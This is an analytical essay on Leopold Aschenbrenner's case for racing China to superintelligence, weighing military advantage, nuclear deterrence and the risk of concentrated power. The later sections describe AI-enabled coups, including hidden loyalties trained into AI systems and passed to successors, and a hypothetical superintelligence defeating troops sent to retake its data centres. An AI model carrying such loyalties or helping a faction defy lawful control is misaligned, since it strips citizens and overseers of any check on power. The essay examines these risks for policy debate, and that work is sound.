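# The argument that democracies must win the race to superintelligence and then offer China a deal

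## The 2024 argument for winning the race to superintelligence

Some people argue that democracies must win the race to superintelligence. They want the United States and its allies to build AI far beyond human ability before China does, use part of their lead to make it safe, and then offer China terms. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the coming decade of AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published a related plan, the entente strategy, that October.

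Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated first in his class in 2021, according to The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* (2026). He worked for the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, and then for OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could keep control of AI systems much smarter than they are. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. By his account, retold in The New Atlantis's *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he had asked outside experts for comments on a safety document, which OpenAI treated as a leak. Weeks later he published the 165-page series and launched an investment fund alongside it.

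Much of the series is about how fast AI will improve, how much electricity and hardware that will take, and how badly AI companies guard their secrets. The argument about China is mainly in two chapters. "The Free World Must Prevail" argues for racing and sets out the terms for the loser, and "IV. The Project" predicts that the US government will take charge of the effort. Both rely on definitions and dates from earlier in the series.

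### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at least as well as people. In the opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner describes it as AI that could do any job a person can do remotely. He also gives a narrower test, which matters more for his purposes, of whether the system could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress once AI systems do the research that improves AI. I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, arguing that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can.

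Aschenbrenner measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, counted in factors of ten. He estimates that computing power for leading models and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about half a factor of ten, or roughly threefold, a year. He expects effective compute to grow by three to six factors of ten between GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and the end of 2027. His best guess is five, a 100,000-fold increase. Effective compute grew by a similar amount between GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and GPT-4, and he likens that change to going from a preschooler to a bright high-school student. He argues that another such jump could well reach AGI, though he warns that the error bars are large.

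*II. From AGI to Superintelligence* argues that a company with AGI could run perhaps 100 million copies of it as researchers. If human researchers improve algorithmic efficiency by half an order of magnitude (about threefold) each year, they would improve it 100,000-fold in a decade. The copies might do that decade of work in a year. Aschenbrenner expects a million times more research effort to speed up progress only about tenfold, because the copies would have to share a limited stock of computers for their experiments.

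Aschenbrenner uses what he calls napkin math to estimate whether the acceleration would sustain itself. Algorithmic efficiency rose about 100-fold in four years, while the relevant staff at a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold. If a 100-fold gain lets the lab run 100 times as many automated researchers, and the next 100-fold gain requires only ten times as many, progress speeds up. But this calculation attributes the whole gain to staff, although the labs' computing power also multiplied over the same years, and Aschenbrenner himself calls computing power for experiments the most important bottleneck. A critic in Nautilus agrees with him that AI will soon outsmart people and improve its own algorithms, but does not expect an explosion to follow.

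### The premises

Aschenbrenner does not number his steps. Put in order, they run as follows:

1. Superintelligence gives its holder a decisive military advantage, meaning a margin large enough to defeat any rival, including its nuclear deterrent, at low cost. Billions of automated scientists would compress decades of weapons research into years. A lead of one to three years could then matter as much as the decades of technological advantage that the US-led coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War. In a fast intelligence explosion, a few months might be enough.
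2. A dictatorship that held superintelligence could become permanent. Past dictators had to fear coups and revolts. A ruler whose soldiers and police were obedient machines would not.
3. China can compete once it mobilises. It could build power plants and data centres faster than the United States, make adequate chips at home, and steal the algorithms or the finished models from American labs.
4. A tight race removes the room for safety. With a two-month lead, the United States would rush through its own intelligence explosion for fear of China's. With two years in hand it could delay for six months at a critical moment, or move a large share of its computing power to safety research.
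5. An early treaty would not hold. A government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see what winning was worth. Each side would expect breakout from the other: leaving or cheating on the agreement fast enough to gain a decisive advantage before anyone could respond.
6. A US-led coalition of democracies must therefore gain a "healthy lead", which he puts at about two years.
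7. Once it is clear that the coalition will win, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would get a promise of noninterference and a share in the peaceful benefits. In return they would accept safety norms and a nonproliferation regime, that is, rules under which most states forgo a dangerous technology in return for security and peaceful benefits.

Aschenbrenner argues that losing the race would be intolerable for military and political reasons, and that China could win it. He also argues, on safety grounds, that a narrow American win would not be enough. If an American project finished only two months ahead of a Chinese one, he thinks the victory would probably be pyrrhic, because both sides would have reached superintelligence without time to control it, and new weapons would repeatedly upset deterrence. His argument therefore requires a large American lead and a coalition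 willing to give up some of it.

Much of this argument depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is. A faster explosion makes a lead of months more valuable, a pause in a close race more dangerous, and breaking a treaty more tempting. If AI took fifteen years to go from AGI to superintelligence, each side would have time to notice the other cheating and catch up, which would weaken several parts of the case for racing. Aschenbrenner thinks that even if the explosion were moderately slower, a lead of a few years would still leave the other side's forces outclassed. But a slower explosion would also give China longer to copy or steal what it lacks, making a two-year lead harder to keep.

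He defends some steps less fully than others. The coalition has to use its lead to work on safety, and he admits that he is not confident a government project would handle such decisions well. The coalition would lose that lead if Chinese spies copied the trained model, so he insists on securing the labs first. The losing side has to prefer the deal to an attack. He expects the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous" at the beginning, and the offer is meant partly to prevent a last attempt at sabotage. The winners also have to restrain themselves, though he writes that anyone would find the temptation of such power difficult to resist.

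### What he predicts and what he wants

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive". He predicts that the US government will take control of the race to superintelligence whether or not anyone thinks it should. He compares the change of mood he expects to the early months of Covid-19, when Washington went within weeks from neglecting the virus to spending trillions of dollars. He thinks the project need not mean nationalisation, and that the leading labs might "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, on terms like those between the Pentagon and Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for chips and power.

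His other claim, a normative one, is that the United States must win. His reason is that free societies can experiment and correct their mistakes, and he fears a superintelligent dictatorship would end that for good. He does not base the claim on the superiority of American values, since he says he does not know what the right values are.

Either claim could be true without the other. Washington could take over the labs and then use them badly, or a private company could reach superintelligence first with no government project, without affecting the argument about China. The claims support each other in one respect. If several American companies are racing among themselves, none can use the national lead to work on safety without falling behind the others, unless they coordinate. A single project under government command could decide to wait. This gives Aschenbrenner a reason to want what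 he predicts, so the chapter contains a good deal of advocacy, including the claim that The Project is "the only sane one" of the options.

### The older race for a technological lead

Americans were talking about an AI race with China well before 2024. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the fear to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology executives soon cited Chinese competition when arguing against regulation, and defence officials cited it when seeking closer ties with the industry. The aim was a general lead in an important technology.

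Aschenbrenner wants something narrower and far more demanding. He writes that American leadership in hypersonic missiles or stealth is highly desirable but not strictly necessary, because a country that falls behind in one or two such fields can make up for it elsewhere. He compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons but expects it to give a greater advantage, since its holder could disarm a nuclear rival. The older case for leadership therefore does not establish his case. One can believe that the United States should sell the most chips, train the best models and supply its armed forces with good software, and still doubt that it would lose its freedom if it reached superintelligence a year later.

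Public debate often fails to distinguish which capabilities a lead is in, how large it is and how long it lasts. Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, raises these questions about Amodei's recent warnings of a Chinese lead. Aschenbrenner's argument at least answers them. The capability is superintelligence, the margin is about two years, and the lead has to last through the intelligence explosion and its unstable aftermath.

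### His dates against late 2026

Aschenbrenner expected AI to outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and AGI to arrive by 2027. He expected the government project in 2027 or 2028. The intelligence explosion would be under way in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence would arrive by 2030. Elsewhere in the series, he wrote that superintelligence could follow AGI within a year, and so arrive by 2028. The later dates allow for the possibility that some parts of a researcher's job prove hard to automate.

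In late 2026 the technical part of this schedule still looks plausible. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026) calls Anthropic's Claude Mythos the first model to raise serious national security concerns. In September Amodei asked his own industry to slow down. Aschenbrenner told investors in November that AI is beginning to improve itself, according to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026), an article on the German stock-market site aktiencheck.

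The political part of Aschenbrenner's forecast has so far been less accurate. In November 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, which created the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, discusses the order alongside a congressional commission's call in late 2024 for a Manhattan Project for AGI. But the leading labs remain separate private companies, and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. When Amodei and others asked for more oversight in September 2026, Trump dismissed the idea and said that whoever wins AI wins. Aschenbrenner expected the government to take the danger seriously and bring reluctant companies into line, but for now Trump wants to win the race without taking command of the labs. Aschenbrenner's deadline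 has not passed, and he did expect Washington to act late.

The forecast dates matter to the policy as well as to the forecaster's reputation. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that a decade's delay would leave time for safety research and for building trust between governments, so measures that look necessary in a three-year race would no longer be needed. He also warned that leaders who believe in a false existential contest can justify almost anything to win it. His technical objections concerned the models of mid-2024 and are a poor guide to those of 2026, but his point about time does not depend on those objections.

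### His financial interest

When the series came out, Axios noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* that Aschenbrenner was an AI investor and so "not a disinterested party". Kannegieter made the same complaint, noting that Aschenbrenner was raising money on the strength of the thesis. His financial interest has since grown very large. His fund invested in chip and memory makers, cloud providers and power companies. Because it had borrowed heavily, it nearly collapsed when AI shares fell in July 2026, and it had to sell most of its public holdings. Hedgeweek reported in *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) that the fund still manages more than $10 billion, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic.

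This financial interest doesn't show that his premises are false, but it is a good reason to check his claims about the speed and scale of AI, since the fund gains directly when other investors come to believe them. The interest is less clearly relevant to his argument about China. A national race would raise demand for chips and electricity, but a government that merged the labs into a defence project might hurt the labs' shareholders.

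His reported statements in 2026 are about the fund, its mistakes and the pace of AI. In the November letter he blamed the summer's losses on borrowing and stood by his view of the technology. We can infer little from this about whether he would still make the case against China as he did in 2024.

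## Whether a lead of months or years would decide the military balance

The case for racing starts from Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could decide the military balance. If he is wrong, coming second would be expensive and humiliating, but a large nuclear power could survive and catch up.

Situational Awareness argues in four steps that a lead of months or years would decide the military balance. First, AI systems would take over research. Second, they would produce a century's worth of military advances in less than a decade. At that pace, a twentieth-century army would have gone from horses and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and intercontinental missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth and precision weapons a couple of years after that. Third, robots would take over physical labour. Robot factories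 would multiply, the economy would grow by tens of per cent a year, and the leading country would produce missile interceptors by the million and drones by the billion. Fourth, the leader would be able to destroy a rival's armed forces without taking significant casualties.

Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science and that many frictions could slow the process. But he argues that a decisive advantage does not require godlike capabilities, because ordinary technological leads have decided wars before.

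*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which argues against a race, identifies two conditions that must hold for a lead to decide the military balance. Superintelligence would have to increase military power very rapidly or suddenly, because with gradual gains other states could run their own projects and keep rough parity. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrents. Katzke and Futerman grant both conditions for the sake of argument, because they dispute what Aschenbrenner concludes from them.

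### What a lead is worth in years of technology

A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal pace, so each year of lead is worth ten years of technology. The last column below gives the pace at which each lead would produce a 20-year gap, the low end of Aschenbrenner's estimate for the Gulf War.

| Lead | Technology gained at ten times the normal pace | Pace needed for a 20-year gap |
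|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.7 years | 120 times normal |
| 6 months | 5 years | 40 times normal |
| 1 year | 10 years | 20 times normal |
| 2 years | 20 years | 10 times normal |
| 3 years | 30 years | about 7 times normal |

These figures slightly overstate the leader's advantage, because the rival makes two years of ordinary progress during a two-year lead. The real gap is about 18 years. If the rival then reaches superintelligence and speeds up by the same factor, the gap stays at 18 years. It shrinks if the rival copies or steals what the leader has invented. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

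Aschenbrenner's two-year lead would give a technology gap of about 20 years, which roughly matches his Gulf War comparison. The one-year lead he also includes would give half that gap, and a two-month lead would give less than two years. For a two-month lead to produce a 20-year gap, the AI systems would have to complete a century of military research in ten months.

He does say that a lead of months could be decisive, but by a different mechanism. In a fast intelligence explosion, a few months might separate AI at roughly human level from AI far above it, and the superior systems might win before anyone had built a new generation of weapons. He suggests that they could shut down older militaries by hacking, threaten every enemy leader with small swarms of drones, or design diseases that target particular ethnic groups. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*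 also treats it as a real possibility that a first mover could gain a "wonder weapon" of this kind, able to override cyber defences and disable command systems.

Hacking is the most plausible way for a lead of months to decide the military balance, because software can act at once on equipment that already exists. Drones and pathogens would take longer because they need production and testing. Whether a lead of months would be decisive therefore depends mostly on how much damage a cyberattack could do and how long the damage would last.

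### The Gulf War comparison

In 1991 Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. By Aschenbrenner's figures, 292 coalition soldiers died against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and the coalition lost 31 tanks against more than 3,000. He attributes the result to the coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years, including guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and through dust.

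In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) accepts that coalition losses in the 1991 Gulf War were extraordinarily low, at 240 dead among 795,000 troops, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. But he rejects the explanation that better technology alone was responsible. The US Marines fought mainly in 1960s-era tanks without the Army's thermal sights or modern armour, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units with the best tanks nearly always lost to a highly skilled resident unit simulating the Soviet-designed tanks that Iraq used.

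Biddle argues that the coalition's technology was so deadly because the Iraqis made mistakes. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. The piles gave no protection and made the tanks' positions visible from thousands of metres away. The Guard's forward posts also failed to warn of the attack.

Researchers had rebuilt one engagement, the Battle of 73 Easting, in a computer simulation, which let Biddle compare the real battle with altered versions. With the historical equipment and Iraqi mistakes, the American force lost two vehicles. When the simulated Iraqis dug in properly and received a warning, the Americans lost almost 50 vehicles, over 70 per cent of their force, despite keeping all their technology. When the Iraqis corrected only one of these two mistakes, they still lost everything and destroyed at most five vehicles.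 Technology also mattered, since an American force without thermal sights and air supremacy lost 40 vehicles to an Iraqi force that made both mistakes.

Biddle concluded from this that new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but changes much less between armies of equal skill. A simulation of one desert battle cannot settle the matter, and some scholars replied that the coalition's technology or its training would have been enough on its own. Even so, Biddle's evidence weakens the comparison. A lead of 20 to 30 years produced an easy victory over an army that made serious errors, and we can infer little from this about the same lead against a competent army. Aschenbrenner's summary also omits the six weeks of bombing before the ground war. He describes the coalition as barely matching Iraq in numbers, but Biddle finds that it clearly outnumbered the Iraqis in the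 theatre as a whole, though not in many of the key battles.

Superintelligence might supply the skill as well as the weapons. An AI commander that made few mistakes and quickly found the enemy's would be very dangerous, since small errors did the simulated Iraqis so much harm. But a country two years behind would have capable AI of its own, and could use it to find its own equivalents of the badly dug tank positions before the fighting started. China has also studied the 1991 war for decades. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), China's military drew lessons mainly about technology and joint operations and gave too little weight to training, so it may share Aschenbrenner's reading of the war.

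### From inventions to armed forces

The Gulf War lead was also in equipment that soldiers already had and knew how to use. The lead Aschenbrenner describes would start in research, which armed forces can take a long time to turn into fighting power.

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, studied this delay for general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and depend on many related inventions. They chose electricity mainly because scholars agree that it is a typical example, and partly because it is often compared with AI. American industry did not electrify on a large scale until the 1920s, about four decades after the invention of the dynamo and the light bulb. Armed forces were slow too. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888 and the British fleet carried wireless sets by 1900, but the Royal Navy's global radio network was still patchy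 in 1914. Germany's air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy took about fifteen years to adopt radio fully, in part because senior officers thought it threatened their authority aboard ship.

Aschenbrenner could reply that people caused these delays, and that superintelligent engineers would invent the related technologies while robots did the building. But even if military adoption sped up tenfold along with research, the 26 years between Hertz's experiment and the Royal Navy's patchy network would shrink to about two and a half years, which is still longer than a two-year lead. Adoption will probably speed up less than research, because some of the obstacles are political. The naval officers who resisted radio were protecting their authority, and generals asked to hand decisions to machines will have more authority to lose.

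Ding and Dafoe's other main finding is more favourable to Aschenbrenner: countries with a weak industrial base in a general-purpose technology can stay behind for a long time. Some scholars instead expect such technologies to spread quickly from leaders to laggards and level the military balance. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in 1904, and its army sponsored research and trained scientists, but it had no leading electrical companies and relied on foreign suppliers for critical parts. At Tannenberg in 1914, it had so little signalling equipment and expertise that the Germans could learn its marching orders, and they took 100,000 prisoners. Russia came far closer to matching Britain in submarines, which need a much narrower set of skills.

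If AI follows the same pattern as electricity, a lead will take longer to matter than Aschenbrenner expects and may then last longer. The number of engineers, factories and power stations behind the technology would matter more than when the first laboratory finished. That should worry Aschenbrenner, who expects China to build power stations and data centres faster than the United States. But Ding and Dafoe warn against generalising from a single case and point out that some AI systems, unlike electricity, can act autonomously.

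### How superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent

Even if the Gulf War analogy holds in other respects, it leaves the hardest part of the claim unproved, because China and Russia have nuclear weapons and Iraq had none. A nuclear deterrent works if enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker's cities. Strategists call this a second-strike capability, and countries protect it by putting missiles in submarines, in hardened silos and on trucks that keep moving.

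Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably let a country defeat an enemy's nuclear deterrent. In his scenario, better sensors would locate even the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would cross the border undetected and sabotage the weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. To show what good defences can already do, he cites an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 per cent. But a 1 per cent failure rate would still let three of the 300 through, and three nuclear warheads could destroy three cities.

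*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the case in more detail and relies more on falling costs than on unknown science. Pimpale argues that a disarming strike is physically possible today, but that countries have never been able to afford the means. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker and can't keep up. If AI does most of the design and engineering and the interceptor's cost falls to $100,000, the leader can outbuild its rival.

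The leader would then have the resources for several enormous projects at once. Radar satellites would look for the wakes of moving submarines and track mobile launchers on land. Other satellites would use lasers to find submarines as deep as 200 metres, though only in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down the missiles that survived. Pimpale adds that very accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands and weaken the moral taboo on nuclear attack.

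Whether such a lead would be decisive depends on how far the cost of military hardware falls. Pimpale expects AI to make it about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, even without advances in robotics, and supports this with the financial accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales take another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all this work at no cost, total costs would fall by about half to two-thirds. For a tenfold reduction, the remaining production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale gives reasons to expect large savings in production too. For example, a satellite's star tracker can sell for over $100,000 but contain perhaps a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. His figures make a large saving plausible but do not establish a tenfold one.

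He also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same, which is much more plausible for a country with no capable AI than for one that is two years behind. His projects would also take years, and the rival would see the satellites and interceptors being deployed. It could use its own AI to respond unless the leader's advantage lasted until the system was complete.

### Fearon's reply

The political scientist James Fearon thinks a nuclear state could respond successfully even without AGI, a term he uses broadly enough to include superintelligence. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, considers each proposed attack and looks for countermeasures.

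If AI might hack the systems that control a government's nuclear weapons, the government can isolate those systems more thoroughly from outside networks and send orders using printed tables of random codes. If AI might find submarines in the open sea, Russia and China could station theirs in Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them. If missile defence became nearly perfect, a country could instead hide nuclear devices on the seabed or smuggle them into the enemy's territory, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Fearon notes that Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered autonomous torpedo, well before AGI.

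He also doubts that any leader could be confident enough to order a first strike. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, bombers, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment, and could never test the whole operation. If a plan has 1,000 independent steps that must all succeed, and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the whole plan has about a 37 per cent chance. The attacker can add backups for the failures it foresees, but the defender can keep adding decoys. Edward Geist, whose work Fearon draws on, expects AI to help with such deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* sums up his view of AI as a "fog of war machine", which would make enemy weapons harder to find with confidence.

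Fearon acknowledges most of the limits of his case. An AI that could brainwash the officers in charge of nuclear weapons, or detect every smuggling attempt, would defeat his countermeasures. He finds such powers fanciful, and argues that anyone who takes them seriously should not want to race for them either, since no government could be trusted with them. He also accepts that AI could make a first strike against today's forces more likely to succeed. Countries would then have to adapt, which would be costly and might create new dangers. Hiding bombs in foreign cities would be a horrifying way to keep the peace, and if the country ahead in AI acted within months, the other side might not have time to do it.

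Fearon's argument is still stronger by the essay's standard of victory without significant casualties. A first strike has to stop nearly every weapon, including those that bypass missile defenses, while the defender needs only a few to get through. The falling costs Pimpale describes help with satellites and interceptors but do much less to stop a bomb in a shipping container. Hacking doesn't show that a lead of months could be enough either, because Fearon expects the loss of command systems to be temporary. The attacker would have to follow up with a physical strike or overthrow the government before those systems came back.

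A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI says that Aschenbrenner could be right but that arsenals might prove quite resistant. No government has tried any of this, and the disagreement is largely about machines that do not exist. Aschenbrenner's confidence that it would be "no contest" goes well beyond the evidence that he or Pimpale offers.

### What a lead could win if deterrence holds

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, told 80,000 Hours in November 2025 that the stakes of the AI competition depend on whether nuclear deterrence survives. One state could dominate all the others if deterrence fails, but if it survives, states will still face serious limits on what they can impose on a nuclear-armed enemy.

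Fearon uses North Korea to show how strong those limits are. The United States has about fourteen times North Korea's population, a far larger economy and thousands more nuclear warheads, yet it cannot safely invade the country or make it give up its weapons. He compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. Even if superintelligence made one side's economy ten times larger, little about this would change. With a two-year lead, China still could not march into Washington, and the United States still could not safely depose the Chinese Communist Party.

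A lead could still decide a war over something that one side values less than its own survival. Fearon's example is Taiwan, where better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack. He thinks AI will probably favour defenders once both sides have it, because attackers must expose themselves to cross ground. But if only one side had it, and could disable the other's communications while keeping its own secure, he thinks that side's conventional forces could become far more powerful, at least for a while. A gap of a year or two might well decide such a war, because the winner would need only a temporary advantage in one region and would not have to attack the other side's nuclear weapons.

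## Authoritarian lock-in and concentrated power inside the winning state

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would protect a dictator from military coups and popular uprisings, whereas nuclear weapons can only keep foreign armies out. That prospect is the political half of his case for racing, and it would matter even if nuclear deterrence survived.

Dictators need soldiers to fire on crowds, police to make arrests, and officials to carry out orders. If enough of them refuse or change sides, the dictator falls. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner describes how AI could end this dependence. Millions of robots would police the population, and AI systems loyal to the dictator would examine every citizen for signs of dissent, using lie detection that almost never failed. The dictator alone could command the entire robotic army and police force, which would obey him perfectly. Coups and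 revolts would have little chance of succeeding, and he could fix his plan for the country in place, which Aschenbrenner calls lock-in.

Aschenbrenner's account leaves some ways for such a regime to end. Dictators die, and he does not explain who would command the machines next, or why the ruler's heirs would not fight over them. The ruler also has to trust the engineers who built the machines. Perfect obedience assumes that someone has solved the problem of controlling superintelligence, which Aschenbrenner considers unsolved. But his argument does not require the regime to last forever, since a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow for 300 years would be terrible enough.

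### The Communist Party's record and its intentions

Aschenbrenner's evidence about China is mostly a list of what the Communist Party has done. He cites estimates that Mao Zedong, whom the Party still honours, caused 40 to 80 million deaths. The Party recently put a million Uyghurs in camps and crushed Hong Kong's freedoms. It tracks phones, keeps DNA databases, censors text messages and recruits people to report on their neighbours. When a student abroad attends a protest, police in China may summon the student's family. Xi Jinping has made himself ruler for life, and the Party says openly that it wants to take Taiwan.

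He also writes that he does not know what the Party intends, and that it might leave other countries alone even if it had superintelligence. He does not want to rely on that, because even a modest chance of irreversible harm is a good reason to act.

The Party's record is much better evidence of how it would rule China than of what it would do to the United States. Most of the abuses on the list happened to people already under its control, and Taiwan is territory it claims. The Party would not have to win the race to lock in its rule at home. It would need only AI good enough to run an obedient police force, which it could build a few years after the Americans. Aschenbrenner's deal would promise not to interfere in China's affairs. The limits he wants on dual-use technology might keep the Party from getting robot police, but that is not why he proposes them. An American win would therefore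 protect Americans and their allies from Chinese domination but would not necessarily help people in China.

More generally, Aschenbrenner prefers an American win because he thinks free societies can correct their mistakes. He quotes Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's 1919 dissent in defence of free speech, which says that "time has upset many fighting faiths". Error correction is a good standard because it does not favour either country in advance, but an American government that nobody could remove or contradict would fail it too.

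### The same power in Washington

Katzke and Futerman base their objection on this point. They agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia if the United States stayed liberal and democratic, but they doubt that it would. The case for racing assumes that whoever controls superintelligence can defeat any foreign army. A company, a project director or part of the security establishment would have to give the system its orders, and those few people would have the same advantage over everyone else in the country, which would make a successful coup far more likely.

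*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, a forum essay, illustrates the problem with an imaginary case. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first superintelligence, and the head of the training programme decides to seize power. The president sends troops to capture the data centres, but the AI defeats them. Congress orders DARPA to hand over control, but DARPA refuses, and nobody can enforce the order even though it is legal.

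This example assumes that the AI obeys the head of the programme and not the law. Katzke and Futerman also consider an AI that would refuse illegal orders, as we want soldiers to do. Such an AI would need moral or constitutional principles that outrank its operators' instructions. Working out what those principles are, and who may change them, would take political philosophers and constitutional lawyers as well as engineers. It would also take time and public debate, and a race would allow little of either because the project would have to move quickly and in secret.

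Even a slow and open project might fail to keep power in check. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 article by Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who ask whether superintelligence is compatible with the republican tradition, in which constitutions limit power so that rulers cannot become despots. If a source of power is great enough, no limit on it may be credible. The best available result might then be a kind despot, which the American founders set out to avoid. This part of the objection applies to building superintelligence at any speed and in any country, while the part about haste and secrecy applies specifically to Aschenbrenner's plan.

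### How a small group could seize power

Forethought, a research organisation, examined the danger in more detail in 2025 in *AI-enabled coups*. It describes three ways in which a few people could take over a country, including a democracy:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally.
- An executive or engineer could train a hidden loyalty into systems that the government later buys. If those systems help to build their successors, they might pass the loyalty on.
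- A few people could keep for themselves the systems that are best at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and use them before anyone else has anything comparable.

The first is the robot army Aschenbrenner describes, but belonging to a different country. The second also threatens dictators, because a ruler who relies on machines has to fear the people who trained them. The third bears most directly on Aschenbrenner's plan. While several companies have systems of similar strength, each can help the government resist the others. If they merge into one project with a long lead over every rival, nobody else has systems strong enough to resist whoever runs it.

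Forethought's remedies address these routes to a coup. Developers can train AI systems to refuse to help with one, outside auditors can search for hidden loyalties, and several bodies can share access to the strongest systems. A government project could do all of this, but a director in a hurry would have reasons to skip most of it.

### Aschenbrenner's case for government command

Aschenbrenner sees the danger of a coup but expects it to come mainly from companies. In "The Project", Situational Awareness warns that individual chief executives might be able to overthrow the US government without help from their staff, most of whom AI would have replaced. A rogue employee might manage it too, because the labs have weak internal controls and do not vet people properly. Aschenbrenner adds that the special governance structures AI labs had adopted collapsed the first time anyone tested them.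 He apparently means OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

People inside the industry have had similar fears. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders, wrote to Elon Musk in 2017 to oppose a structure that would have let him "become a dictator" if he chose to.

Aschenbrenner prefers a government to private companies because courts, elections, laws and professional norms have restrained American power for more than two centuries. He calls this reasoning Burkean, after Edmund Burke, who trusted long-tested institutions. He argues that the American military could already seize the country, yet nobody tries to keep it in check by giving private companies nuclear weapons. Allied governments in the project would add another check. He also wants Congress involved, since the Manhattan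 Project was kept secret from most of Congress and even from the vice-president, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the leading officials.

This is a strong case against leaving superintelligence to a company chief, but a weaker defence of the government project, because one of the checks he lists is generals who refuse illegal orders. By his own account of dictatorship, obedient machines would remove that check. Today the American military could seize power only if a great many people cooperated. Judges and members of Congress also depend on others to carry out their decisions. These institutions are well tested, but only under conditions where the use of force required human cooperation.

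Senate confirmation would keep out some unsuitable people, but it would not stop an official who changed his mind later. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes stronger controls without taking a position on whether the project should exist. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority over important decisions, such as training a new model or giving it wider access. A supermajority would have to agree before the work passed certain checkpoints. Staff could formally object and stay anonymous by having someone else present their case. She notes that existing law might not protect them, because it covers contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", and the dangers of advanced AI are hard to specify in advance.

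Most of her measures address accidents and AI that escapes control, but she also wants the project to plan for an internal power grab. A board with authority from Congress would make a power grab harder, as long as the AI systems and the people guarding them accepted the board's authority. Aschenbrenner says almost nothing about how to ensure they would. He asks how the project's checks and balances will work but mostly leaves the question open, remarking that hardly anyone has tried to answer it.

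The choice between a government and a company is also less clear-cut than he suggests. He admits in a note that the joint venture he expects would be more private than any previous arrangement for a weapon of mass destruction, since no company may hold a finished nuclear bomb. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue in *AGI, governments, and free societies* that AGI could undermine freedom either by making the state strong enough to control everyone or by making private actors so strong that the state loses its legitimacy. Combining state and private power could leave the government dependent on a few companies and the public unable to control either.

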